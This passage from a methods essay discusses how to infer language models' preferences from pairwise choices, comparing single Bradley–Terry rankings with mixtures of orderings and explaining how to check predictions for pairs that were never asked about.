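A mixture with one ordering always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so something else must be causing the shortfall in the three middle rows, perhaps noise that differs from pair to pair. The highest counts of orderings are uncertain because, in tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, the most it allowed. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings. Questions with three options might help to distinguish the two, as they did for people's choices between dishes.

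A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st out of 50 in its main one. Denver's population is a fact, so the different positions presumably reflect confusion about it. A single ranking that averaged these positions would match none of the orderings, and would poorly predict how the model would compare Denver with a medium-sized city it hadn't been asked about.

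### Predicting a pair that nobody asked about

For some unseen pairs, the predicted favourite is the same whether the language model has one ordering or several. Suppose it chooses A over B 95% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Bradley–Terry predicts that it would choose A over C 99% of the time. For mixtures of consistent orderings, including the kind Chawla and colleagues use, the lower limit given earlier is 85%, so both approaches favour A.

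A learner can use this limit to check the fitted utilities. If 500 outcomes are each compared with 36 randomly chosen opponents, any two outcomes A and C share between two and three opponents on average. If the frequency with which A beats a shared opponent and the frequency with which that opponent beats C add up to more than 150%, then A beats C more than half the time under every mixture of orderings. When no shared opponent or longer chain passes this check, ranking A above C depends on assuming a single ordering. Adaptive selection makes the check harder to pass because it favours close comparisons, where frequencies are nearer 50%.

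In such cases, fitting a mixture to a sparse sample may not help much. Chawla and colleagues fitted theirs to four fifths of all pairs, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' questions covered about 7%. Five orderings of 500 outcomes would involve about 2,500 utilities, with fewer than 9,000 frequencies to estimate them from. With so little data, a single ordering could well predict unseen pairs better than a mixture, even if the language model has several orderings.

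A learner can usually go back and ask a language model about a pair missing from the sample, which isn't possible with most human choosers. Twenty more answers cost very little, so if one particular pair matters, the learner should ask about it directly. If the list is short, it can ask about every pair. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* does this for people, companies and countries, using models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It combines the answers into Bradley–Terry rankings but also publishes the result for each pair, so a reader can look up a comparison without relying on the ranking.

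Asking the model directly whether it prefers A to C works only if the learner wants to know how the model would answer that question. To find out whether the model would write a better essay for A than for C, the learner would have to offer each as a prize and compare the essays, as Zhou and Ackerman did.
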